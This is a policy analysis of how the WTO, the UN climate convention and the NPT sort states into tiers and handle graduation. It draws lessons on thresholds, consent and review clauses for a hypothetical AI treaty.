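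The four criteria would have ended special treatment for Singapore and Qatar, but also for much poorer countries. G20 membership alone would have disqualified India, although a table in the American paper put its human development score at 0.640, below the world average of 0.728. Viet Nam would have been disqualified by its share of trade, although the World Bank classed it as lower-middle-income until July 2026. Two of the criteria also relied on membership of groups that weren't designed to determine who should get special treatment. The G20 has no formula for membership, and a government that wanted to keep special treatment could choose not to apply to the OECD. The United States conceded that a country's level of development can't be inferred from its absence from the OECD.

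### The reply from China, India, South Africa and others

China, India, South Africa and Venezuela answered within days, and six more governments had signed by March 2019. They argued that special treatment was a right that developing countries had negotiated in exchange for concessions, and that no other member could interfere with a country's decision to use it. They also pointed out that rich countries had enjoyed exceptions under other names. A 1955 waiver let the United States restrict farm imports for almost 40 years, and its textile quotas lasted more than 43 years. Developed members still held over 90% of all entitlements to the most trade-distorting farm subsidies, worth nearly $160 billion.

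This history undermines the American claim that all the rules apply to developed countries, but it doesn't explain why Qatar should have the same rights as Kenya. Most of the joint paper's evidence concerned large countries with many poor people, such as India, Indonesia and China. Its main statistical claim, that the gap with rich countries had widened, also depends on how one measures a gap. The paper's figures for value added per farm worker show the problem:

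| | 1995–1997 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $31,003 | $80,040 |
| China | $1,073 | $5,323 |
| Difference | $29,930 | $74,717 |
| American figure as a multiple of China's | 29 | 15 |

The difference in dollars more than doubled while China was catching up quickly in relative terms. The four governments reported that the multiple had risen for India and Indonesia, but did not give the later multiple for China, which had nearly halved.

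The two sides chose different statistics because they disagreed about what the status is for. The United States mostly looked at totals, such as a country's share of world exports, because the total determines how much other members lose when the country is exempt. China and its partners insisted on figures per person, which better reflect how easily a society can adjust. Both measures are reasonable for their purposes, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a large, fairly poor country. An AI treaty would also have to choose between totals and figures per person. The United States noted in its paper that China had none of the world's 500 most powerful computers in 1994 and 227 in 2018. If the danger comes from what a state can build, the treaty would need to look at totals like these, and income per person would be almost irrelevant.

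The claim that self-declaration paralyses negotiations is harder to test. The four governments' best counterexample is the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, the customs agreement that Kazakhstan wanted more time to apply. Members concluded it without deciding who qualified as a developing country. Each developing member sorted the provisions into three groups: those it could apply at once, those that needed more time, and those that needed both time and help. China put 94% of the provisions in the first group and none in the third.

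But this agreement was an easy case, because a country gains from faster customs procedures whatever its neighbours do. Governments are less likely to volunteer for cuts to their own farm subsidies. Even the American ambassador to the WTO did not blame self-declaration alone. *Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea* (Shea, 2020) called the causes "complex and varied", listing first the WTO's appeal judges overstepping their powers and members hiding information about their policies.

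### Giving up new benefits and keeping the status

The WTO's General Council decides by consensus, so the members that stood to lose could block the American draft. President Trump turned to pressure, and in a memorandum of 26 July 2019 he told the US Trade Representative to seek changes at the WTO. Without substantial progress within 90 days, the United States would no longer treat a member as a developing country if it believed the member had wrongly claimed that status. The memorandum named Singapore, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey and several Gulf states, and criticised China at length.

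Five economies have promised to forgo special treatment in WTO negotiations, two of them before the memorandum:

| Economy | Date of promise | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | September 2018 | Made at a routine WTO review of its trade policy |
| Brazil | March 2019 | Made in a joint statement with the American president, who backed Brazil's bid to join the OECD |
| Singapore | September 2019 | Made within two months of the memorandum |
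| South Korea | October 2019 | Made as the 90-day deadline expired |
| China | September 2025 | Made during trade talks with the United States |

Like the European countries that left the Montreal Protocol's lighter tier, Brazil valued something else more than the exemption. South Korea's timing suggests that the threat worked, but its government gave up little that it was already using. According to Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-preparation site, South Korea had kept the status mainly to protect its farmers, with a tariff of more than 500% on rice. Its promise was about future negotiations, so it did not affect that tariff.

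The United States also made a change that didn't need other countries' consent. In February 2020 the US Trade Representative narrowed the list of countries that get lenient treatment in American investigations of subsidised imports. One test was a 0.5% share of world trade, and the new list left out China, India, Brazil and South Africa, among others. The criteria were much like those the WTO had refused, but they applied only to benefits that the United States controlled.

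After China had held out for six years, its premier, Li Qiang, told a meeting at the UN on 23 September 2025 that it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current and future WTO negotiations. Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) reports that a Chinese diplomat in Geneva said the next day that China remained a developing country, at the WTO and everywhere else, and kept its rights under existing agreements. *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status* (Kanth, 2025) quotes a formal position paper, which adds that China kept any solutions it had already agreed with other members in current negotiations, and that its decision set no precedent for any other organisation or treaty. That includes the Montreal Protocol, so the decision doesn't help those who want to reclassify China there.

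China gave up a bargaining tool. It had used special treatment to ask for flexibility on agriculture and fisheries subsidies, and Lenk expects it to face stricter requirements in future agreements. But China had already been relying on special treatment less. It had claimed none in talks on the regulation of services, and had offered to forgo it on fisheries if other members met its main concerns.

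Several negotiators told Kanth that China's promise might not mean much when so few negotiations were under way, and Third World Network reported that the United States raised sharp concerns about the promise at the General Council in October. More than a year later, there has been little chance to test it. The director-general told members on 30 November 2026 that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). It is also unclear whether anyone could hold China to the promise, since China announced a policy and did not amend its treaty commitments.

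### The reform talks of 2026

Ministers took up the question again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. In *Push to Dismantle Development at the WTO*, a critical account, Goh (2026) reports that the United States called self-designation the root cause of the WTO's dysfunction. The United States now wanted members to assess flexibility case by case, a large change from the automatic rule of 2019. The EU asked about thresholds and transition periods. China agreed that special treatment could better fit members at different levels of development, but it rejected eligibility criteria imposed from outside and offered the Trade Facilitation Agreement as a model.

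The ministers didn't settle the question. They adopted a decision on how to apply special treatment in the rules on food safety and technical standards, but sent a draft declaration on WTO reform back to Geneva. The conference chair hoped members would adopt it there in May, according to his summary in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). In May, the chair of the General Council promised more consultations and a report in July, according to *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum*.

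In June, members appointed an ambassador to coordinate talks on development, including whether more advanced countries should get less special treatment. By late October the ambassador was holding small meetings to identify what the WTO (2026) called "recurring themes for future discussions". Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) quotes an expert who found the coordinators' reports "soul destroying reading". Members are aiming for some outcome at the next ministerial conference, in 2028.

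WTO members have found it easier to discuss what the special provisions should contain than who may use them. In July they agreed on a decision about technology transfer to the least developed countries. On 26 November they considered proposals on import restrictions during balance-of-payments trouble and on how customs officers value goods, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). Neither proposal would require any member to graduate.

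### Two numbers that members did accept

WTO members have had a numerical graduation rule since 1995, but only for export subsidies. The Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures prohibits governments from paying firms on condition that they export. Most developing countries had eight years to stop. An annex exempts the least developed countries and 20 other named countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Bolivia. Each of those 20 loses its exemption when its income reaches $1,000 per person.

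In 2001, ministers made it easier to stay under this threshold. They decided to count in constant 1990 dollars, so that inflation alone would not push a country over, and to require three consecutive years above the line. They also allowed any country whose income fell below $1,000 again to regain its earlier status. The WTO Secretariat does the calculation each year from World Bank data, without needing a committee vote.

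India is the best-known case. In July 2017 the Secretariat's figures showed that India had been above the threshold in 2013, 2014 and 2015. India accepted that it had graduated, but argued that it now had eight years to phase out its subsidies, as other developing countries once did. The United States brought a case, and in October 2019 a WTO panel ruled that the eight years had run from 1995 for everyone and had ended long ago, so India had no transition period.

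The ruling came almost six years after the end of India's first year above the threshold. India appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which stopped functioning weeks later because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never took effect. India still replaced its largest export scheme at the start of 2021. The automatic part of the rule worked, in that nobody seriously disputed India's income, but the parties disagreed about the transition period, which the drafters had left unclear.

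The agreement's other threshold applies to products. A developing country is "export competitive" in a product once it has supplied at least 3.25% of world trade in it for two consecutive years. It must then phase out export subsidies for that product over two years, or eight if it is listed in the annex. The rule applies only if the exporting country reports that it has passed the threshold, which it has little reason to do, or another member asks the Secretariat to calculate its share. The United States requested a calculation for Indian textiles and clothing in 2010, and the Secretariat found that India had passed the threshold. The two governments then disagreed about when the eight years had begun.

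In their 2019 paper, China, India, South Africa and Venezuela wrote that WTO agreements always measure development per person, and cited the subsidies agreement as evidence. The agreement's $1,000 threshold is per person, but its 3.25% threshold is based only on a country's share of the market, whatever its population, much like the American proposal. Developing countries had accepted both kinds of measure when only one type of subsidy was at stake.

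They probably accepted these thresholds because they gained something in return. Without the annex, India would have had to end its export subsidies by 2003, like most other developing countries. The $1,000 threshold came with a longer exemption, and India's income was then less than half that amount, so graduation must have seemed remote. The thresholds also belonged to a large package of trade agreements in which every government could point to some gain. In 2019, by contrast, developing countries already had the right to declare their own status. The American criteria would have taken that right from India and China as soon as they were adopted, with nothing specific in return. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by including the threshold in the text that first grants lighter duties, while most of the states that will eventually cross it are still far below it.

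## Why have the climate convention's country lists barely changed?

The negotiators of the 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC) named the countries with heavier duties in two lists at the end of the treaty, rather than setting a threshold like the $1,000 in the WTO's subsidies agreement. Since then, only six countries, with fewer than 10 million people between them, have moved onto the longer list, and one has left the shorter list. Each of the seven agreed to its own change.

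The longer list, Annex I, contains the rich industrial countries plus Russia and other formerly communist states in Europe. These countries promised to adopt policies to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for Annex I countries alone. Annex II contains only the rich countries, which must also provide money to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Countries outside Annex I are called "non-Annex I" parties. They have general duties, such as reporting emissions, and can ask for that money.

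The 1992 lists reflected political groupings more than income. According to UNFCCC's *Proposal from the Russian Federation to amend article 4, paragraph 2 (f)* (2011), negotiators based them on OECD membership. Turkey belonged to the OECD, so it was put in Annex II and was supposed to provide funding. Singapore, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had several times Turkey's income per person but were in neither annex. Singapore was already richer than Greece and Portugal, which were in both. The lists also didn't change to match the OECD as it grew. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994, South Korea in 1996 and Chile in 2010, and all three are still outside both annexes.

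### Moving a country takes its approval

The negotiators expected to revise the lists. Article 4(2)(f) required the parties to review the available information by 31 December 1998 and decide on any changes, "with the approval of the Party concerned". The rest of the procedure is fairly easy, because a change to an annex takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, except for those that object, and governments don't each have to ratify it. But the approval clause gives every country a veto over its own graduation. Under the ozone treaty, countries have in practice left the lighter tier only at their own request, whereas the climate convention makes their consent a written requirement.

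When the review came due, the country under discussion was Turkey, which wanted lighter duties. Pakistan and Azerbaijan had asked in 1997 for Turkey's removal from both lists. A draft decision from the November 1998 meeting, UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f)* (1998), noted new information about Turkey and postponed the matter for another year. Article 4.2(f) set no deadline for reviewing the lists again after 1998.

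Turkey stayed out of the convention while it was in Annex II. In 2000 it narrowed its request, asking to leave Annex II but not Annex I. The parties agreed in UNFCCC's *Amendment to the list in Annex II to the Convention* (2001) and welcomed Turkey's intention to join, which it did in 2004. Being in the wrong tier had therefore kept a sizeable country out of the convention for a decade. Turkey later asked to leave Annex I as well, and the request was on the agenda for the 2021 meeting (UNFCCC, 2021), but the parties never granted it.

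These are all the changes so far:

| Year of decision | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco joined Annex I; the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia | Each country approved |
| 2001 | Turkey left Annex II | Turkey asked for it |
| 2009 | Malta joined Annex I | Malta had joined the EU |
| 2011 | Cyprus joined Annex I | Cyprus had joined the EU |

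Cyprus wanted the same legal footing as the other EU members in Annex I, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. EU law already limited its emissions, so the move added little burden. Croatia, Slovenia, Malta and Cyprus also asked to leave the ozone treaty's lighter tier, so largely the same small group of European countries graduated voluntarily in both treaties. None of them joined Annex II, whose members have to pay, and no other country has volunteered to join it in 34 years.

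Kazakhstan's experience shows that a country's own consent may not be enough to change its listing. At the 1998 meeting, Kazakhstan and Argentina became the first countries outside the annexes to offer to limit their emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Conference of the Parties 4*. Kazakhstan was willing to make its limits legally binding, edie's *Climate talks agree deadline* reported. But other developing countries had an item on voluntary commitments struck from the meeting's agenda, presumably because they feared pressure to follow. Kazakhstan then asked to join Annex I, and the parties never amended the list. Some may also have suspected that Kazakhstan wanted spare emission allowances to sell, which a target based on 1990 could have given it because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

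Kazakhstan eventually gained Annex I status under the Kyoto Protocol by an indirect route. The convention lets any country accept the Annex I emission duties by notifying the UN, and the protocol treats a country that does so as an Annex I party. Kazakhstan still needed an emissions target, and its proposal for one was on the UNFCCC (2011) agenda for the protocol's members. In December 2012 they agreed on a target for 2013 to 2020, as part of an amendment that three quarters of them had to ratify. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

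### Russia's proposal for regular reviews

In May 2011 Russia proposed adding a sentence to Article 4(2)(f) that would have the parties review the lists periodically until the convention's objective was achieved. The proposal kept the clause requiring a country's approval before it changes lists. Canada's delegate pointed out that the proposal would not compel any country to move. The parties still have not adopted it after 15 years.

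Russia tried to force a decision at the 2011 meeting in Durban, according to Chee's *Deep divide over Russian proposal to amend UNFCCC Article 4.2(f)*, a report for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries. The convention allows a three-quarters majority to adopt an amendment as a last resort, once the parties have exhausted all efforts at consensus. Russia said they had, and asked for a vote. China disagreed, and India argued that the parties must decide by consensus whether those efforts had been exhausted. On India's reading, any country that opposes an amendment can also prevent a vote on it.

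Russia had no general voting rule to rely on. The parties have never adopted their rules of procedure, so at each meeting they apply a draft that leaves out rule 42, which covers voting. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow a vote as a last resort, but that proposal has also stalled.

The parties discussed the Russian proposal again in Doha a year later, and Chee reports much the same division in *Deep divide over Russia's proposal to amend Convention*. Australia, Canada, Belarus, Turkey and the United States supported the proposal or its aims. China replied that the convention already allowed changes to the lists, citing Turkey's removal from Annex II and the addition of Malta and Belarus to Annex I. (Belarus was a poor example, since it had been in Annex I from the beginning.) Turkey answered that its removal had taken hard negotiation and would have come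 sooner if the mechanism were efficient. Saudi Arabia took Turkey's case as proof that countries could join or leave the lists.

By 2016 Russia was suggesting that the parties set its own proposal aside because the schedule was crowded, according to Third World Network. The parties set it aside again in 2024. Under the draft rules, any item the parties haven't finished automatically goes onto the agenda of their next regular meeting. The proposal therefore reappeared in UNFCCC's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025), and it was still on the agenda in UNFCCC's *COP 31*, for the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey.

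Judging by an older item on the same agenda, Russia's sentence would probably have achieved little anyway. The convention also requires the parties to review whether the emission duties of Annex I countries are adequate. The second review was due by the end of 1998, with more at regular intervals until the parties met the convention's objective, which is almost exactly the arrangement Russia wanted for the lists. In 1998 the parties failed to agree on the outcome of the second review. At every conference from 2011 to 2024 they adopted the agenda with the item set aside, and it was still on the agenda in Antalya, 28 years late. An AI treaty that only required its members to review the tiers every two years could end up in the same position. It would also need to specify what happens to a state's tier if the members don't reach a decision.

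### The arguments over reopening the lists

Some countries outside the annexes have grown much richer since 1992. By the World Bank's measure, China's income per person rose from about $400 that year to more than $13,000 in 2024, just short of the high-income threshold. Inflation explains little of China's rise, since American prices only slightly more than doubled. Over the same period, South Korea's income per person rose from around $8,000 to more than $35,000, and Singapore's from around $15,000 to more than $70,000. Ukraine, which has been in Annex I from the start, has less than half China's income per person.

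Emissions have changed as much. In 1992 China emitted about 2.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, roughly half as much as the United States. It now emits around 12 billion tonnes, about two and a half times as much as the United States. The International Energy Agency expects China's energy emissions to peak before 2030 and then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). India's emissions have grown nearly fivefold since 1992, but its emissions per person are still only about half the world average.

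The American delegate in Doha pointed out that several of the ten largest economies and emitters were outside Annex I, and concluded that the lists no longer matched reality. Opponents considered this irrelevant because, in their view, the lists reflect who caused the problem. Saudi Arabia's delegate said that changes since 1990 could not compare with 150 years of historical responsibility. The convention's preamble supports this view by attributing the largest share of both past emissions and emissions at the time to developed countries (United Nations, 1992).

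The claim about current emissions is no longer true, since Annex I countries now produce only about a third of the world's carbon dioxide. The claim about past emissions is still true, but less so each year, and China's share of all emissions since 1850 is now close to the EU's. Historical responsibility is a good reason not to sort countries by present income alone, but a weaker reason never to sort them again. The parties could account for it by making past emissions the criterion and setting a threshold, which China would cross at some point, but none of the opponents in Chee's accounts suggested this.

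This part of the dispute would probably be milder in an AI treaty. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 is still warming the planet, whereas the danger from AI depends mostly on what states can build and run now. A state's history of training models would matter mainly as evidence of its skill.

Developing countries also argue that rich countries have not met their own commitments. India's delegate said in Doha that developing countries had pledged larger emission cuts than developed ones, which had "turned the Convention upside down". Iran's delegate feared that the Russian proposal would let rich countries evade their commitments. Rich countries' record on climate finance gives developing countries some grounds for distrust. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, but reached that amount two years late. A critic quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, said they had also failed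 to double their funding for adaptation to $40 billion by 2025. The United States has since withdrawn support it had already committed to climate funds, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. Public pledges to help developing countries fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to a Carbon Brief count republished in Resilience's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026).

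A government that has watched this happen has good reason to suspect that "updating the lists" means asking new countries to cover what others have stopped paying. But the shortfall also strengthens the case for finding more contributors. A poor country facing floods needs the money whether it comes from Germany or Qatar, and broken American promises don't reduce Qatar's ability to help.

### Paris made the lists matter less, except for money

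The American delegate in Doha had foreseen a system in which the annexes still existed but no longer mattered much for cutting emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is close to that. Every party writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years that should go further than the last. The agreement never mentions the annexes, and it refers to "developed" and "developing" countries without defining either. Developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move toward such targets over time.

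Each developing country can therefore graduate in stages, at its own pace and without losing its status. On 24 September 2025, the day after its promise at the WTO, China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035. For decades it had avoided such a target, which might then have implied that it was a developed country.

By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the Antalya conference. But nobody can require a country to offer more. By the draft's figures, the current plans would lead to around 2.6°C of warming even if fully carried out. That is well below the 4°C or more in some projections from before the Paris Agreement, but still well above the agreement's goals. In Antalya, the parties couldn't even agree on guidance about what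 the plans should contain.

Money is harder to treat this way, because countries have to agree on who pays into a fund and who draws from it. Article 9 of the Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide finance and encourages others to do so voluntarily. In practice, the obligation has stayed with the countries in Annex II.

Rich governments tried to change this at the 2024 conference in Baku, where the parties had to set a new finance goal, by pressing for China and the Gulf states to be among the contributors. The parties settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead, and a looser aim of $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. Developing countries may contribute voluntarily without affecting their status. The parties also allowed all climate lending by the multilateral development banks to count toward the $300 billion, including the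 part backed by capital from China and other developing countries. This widened the contributor base somewhat without requiring any country to graduate.

China had already been paying on its own terms. Its vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, said in Baku that it had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan, about $24.5 billion, for other developing countries since 2016. This gives China credit for helping without a duty to continue. Donors cannot hold it to a share. The same is largely true of rich countries, because the $300 billion is a collective goal. The Wuppertal Institut, a German research institute, noted in its *COP30 Report* how hard it would be to hold each developed country to its part.

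OGN News reported that some developing countries also complained that rich countries could meet the goal without giving much more, because it covers so many kinds of finance. The Antalya draft put developing countries' own estimates of their needs at $455 billion to $584 billion a year until 2030.

That draft kept the old division. It said that developed countries should take the lead and recalled the duty to support developing ones. It also noted "with concern" that developed countries had missed the cuts of 25% to 40% by 2020 that scientists had called for. The parties never adopted the draft. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the final pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the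 failure. Both accounts attribute the collapse to disagreement over fossil fuels, not to the division between developed and developing countries.

The parties did adopt a separate decision on finance, where the main dispute was over the division between developed and developing countries. *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that developed countries kept raising "new contributors" and a wider contributor base, and that Switzerland proposed a separate strand of work on the issue. Developing countries wanted to discuss only the duty of developed countries to pay. The adopted text covers that duty "in the context of Article 9" as a whole, so each side can keep arguing for its own reading. The talks will run through 2027 and 2028, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

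## What happens to states that cross the nuclear threshold after the cut-off date?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines its upper tier by a date that has passed, so no country can now join that tier, whereas a country can move onto the climate convention's longer list by agreeing to. Four states outside the NPT's upper tier have acquired nuclear weapons. India has come closest to graduating, through a special deal that gave it access to nuclear trade in return for some new duties.

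### A tier that closed before the treaty opened

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (later succeeded by Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

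Because the criterion is a fact about the past, nobody has to measure anything or confirm it later. The choice of date also prevented a race to test. The cut-off came 18 months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so a hurried test would have gained governments nothing.

Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire them, and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, a duty that matters mainly for the states that have nuclear weapons.

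In theory, the parties could add a sixth nuclear-weapon state by amending the treaty under Article VIII. A majority of the 191 parties would have to vote in favor, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's 35-member board. The same combination of states would then have to ratify the amendment. So more than 30 governments each have a veto. China would have to approve adding India, and the United States would have to approve adding North Korea. Board members that gave up the option of building weapons would have to reward a country that hadn't. The parties have never amended the treaty.

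A newly armed state can still join the treaty, but only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to give up its weapons. In 2024, members were still calling on states outside the treaty to join on those terms "without further delay and without preconditions", according to a United Nations summary of preparatory talks.

### Four states that crossed and one that went back

India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998. Pakistan tested its own later that month. Neither country had signed the treaty, so the tests did not violate it.

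Israel hasn't signed either, and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Many historians think it had a usable device by 1967, but a device it hadn't exploded would not have met the definition. A United Nations meeting record shows that in the 2024 talks, one group of states wanted all parties to press Israel to join as a non-nuclear-weapon party with all its facilities under safeguards.

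Of the four, only North Korea joined the lower tier before crossing the threshold. It acceded in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a weapon in 2006. The parties have never settled whether it left, and the figure of 191 parties still includes it.

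L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of 12,241 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2025. The four latecomers had about 490 of them, while Russia and the United States together had 90%.

South Africa had secretly built six bombs by the end of the 1980s, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It admitted to the programme only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to compare years of production records with the material that remained, and they found no sign that any was missing. The treaty offered a respectable status to a state that disarmed, but this was probably not South Africa's main reason for disarming, since the wars on its borders were ending and its government was preparing to give up white minority rule. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine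 accepted the same status in 1993 and 1994 as they gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, although Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made that bargain look worse.

### The deal with India

India's 1974 test led exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members and sets common guidelines for nuclear sales. Since 1992 those guidelines have generally barred members from selling reactors or fuel to any state other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, which India could not do while keeping its weapons.

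In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a way around the problem. The White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005) records Bush's view of India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", a category that doesn't exist in the NPT. India would take on "the same responsibilities and practices" as other leading countries with such technology, and receive the same benefits. The two governments had in effect created a third tier with India as its only member. The next day an American official, Nicholas Burns, denied that the United States was recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, the Arms Control Association reported. Singh assured his parliament that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme.

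India's main task was to separate its civil facilities from its military ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 report for the US Congress, describes the plan that India and the United States agreed in March 2006. India would have 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, up from six. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, along with India's fast breeder reactors, enrichment plants and most of its reprocessing plants.

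India decided for itself which of its nuclear facilities were civilian and which were military. It kept some facilities off the civilian list because they stood inside a larger strategic complex, even though they did no strategic work, and it let military reactors keep supplying electricity to the public grid. It also kept the right to classify any reactor it built later. India's discretion is checked by the rule that a facility must be under safeguards to receive foreign help. The head of India's Atomic Energy Commission said in 2008 that India would identify a facility as civilian only if it benefited from full cooperation with other countries. India therefore has a strong incentive to place a power station under safeguards if it needs imported uranium, but the rule gives it no reason to do the same for a plant that makes plutonium for bombs.

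On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The NSG's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* lists the steps that India had "voluntarily taken" and allows members to sell to India's safeguarded civil facilities. Several members had wanted the exemption to lapse if India tested another weapon, and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs. The final text contains neither condition. New Zealand declared that an Indian test would void the exemption, but the NSG would have to agree by consensus to cut off supplies.

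The day before, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) had affirmed India's commitment to the universal elimination of nuclear weapons and restated its voluntary moratorium on testing. Several governments said the statement had persuaded them, although the Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in it. The day before the statement, a spokesman for India's ruling party had said that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if the national interest required it.

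| Subject | What India took on | What it did not take on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Safeguards on the facilities it declares civilian | Safeguards on its other facilities |
| Extra reporting to the IAEA | Information about its nuclear exports | Most provisions of the IAEA's model protocol for detecting undeclared work |
| Testing | A voluntary moratorium | A binding ban |
| Material for weapons | Support for negotiating a treaty to end production | A halt to production in the meantime |
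| Exports | NSG guidelines, and no transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | The NPT's binding duty not to help other states get weapons |
| Disarmament | Support for it as a policy | The NPT's duty to negotiate |

India's obligations are in some ways close to those of the five. Like them, it chooses which of its facilities to offer for inspection. The largest differences concern testing and the production of weapons material. Unlike India, all five have signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, although the United States and China never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. All except China have also announced that they no longer produce material for weapons.

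### What the waiver bought, and what it didn't

In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) called the waiver the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". France and Russia signed cooperation agreements with India within about three months. The French company Areva delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, and Kazakhstan also became a supplier.

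Some of the benefits were less secure than India had expected. In 2011 the NSG made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to The Hindu, India's foreign minister told parliament that the 2008 exemption had involved commitments by both sides and that India's partners must honour theirs. But the exemption was only a statement of policy, so India had no treaty to enforce and the NSG's members could narrow the exemption without India's consent.

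India has also failed to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The United States announced its support for India's membership in 2010, and India formally applied in 2016. *India's Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Parekh, 2026), which favours admission, names China, Austria, Ireland and Switzerland among the opponents. The NSG decides by consensus, so any one member can block India. Members treat NPT membership as a factor to consider rather than a requirement, and Parekh points out that France belonged to the group long before it joined the NPT in 1992. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because France had tested a weapon in 1960 and so met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state even before joining.

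Pakistan also applied in 2016, and China argues that the NSG should consider other states outside the NPT alongside India. Parekh would replace the treaty test with criteria such as a country's record on proliferation, testing, disarmament and safety. That would amount to a graduation rule for access to the group. India would probably pass, but Pakistan might not, because the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. China therefore has little reason to accept such criteria. Ten years after applying, India was still collecting statements of support. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports one from Slovakia in June 2026.

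### Does accommodation reward proliferation?

Opponents of opening the upper tier worry about the precedent an exception would set. About 185 states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India got much of that access without making the promise. If it also gained formal recognition, a government considering a bomb could expect a few decades of sanctions followed by acceptance. Pakistan's application suggests that when one state is granted an exception, another will soon ask for the same.

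Critics of the waiver also argued that imported fuel for India's power stations would free its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Supporters could point to eight more reactors under inspection and stricter export controls. Both points are sound, but the inspections do little to limit India's arsenal because India excluded the facilities most useful for weapons.

India objects that the NPT is discriminatory, since it lets five states keep weapons it forbids to everyone else. A more practical objection is that a closed tier leaves some armed states without the duties that recognised ones carry. For example, the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others get the bomb, but it never bound Pakistan, where A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. A treaty obligation might not have stopped Khan, whose government denied authorising the sales, but it would have given other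 states a clear breach to complain about. In 2004, within three months of Khan's public confession, the UN Security Council closed part of this gap without recognising any more nuclear-weapon states. It ordered all states to adopt export controls and to keep nuclear weapons away from non-state groups.

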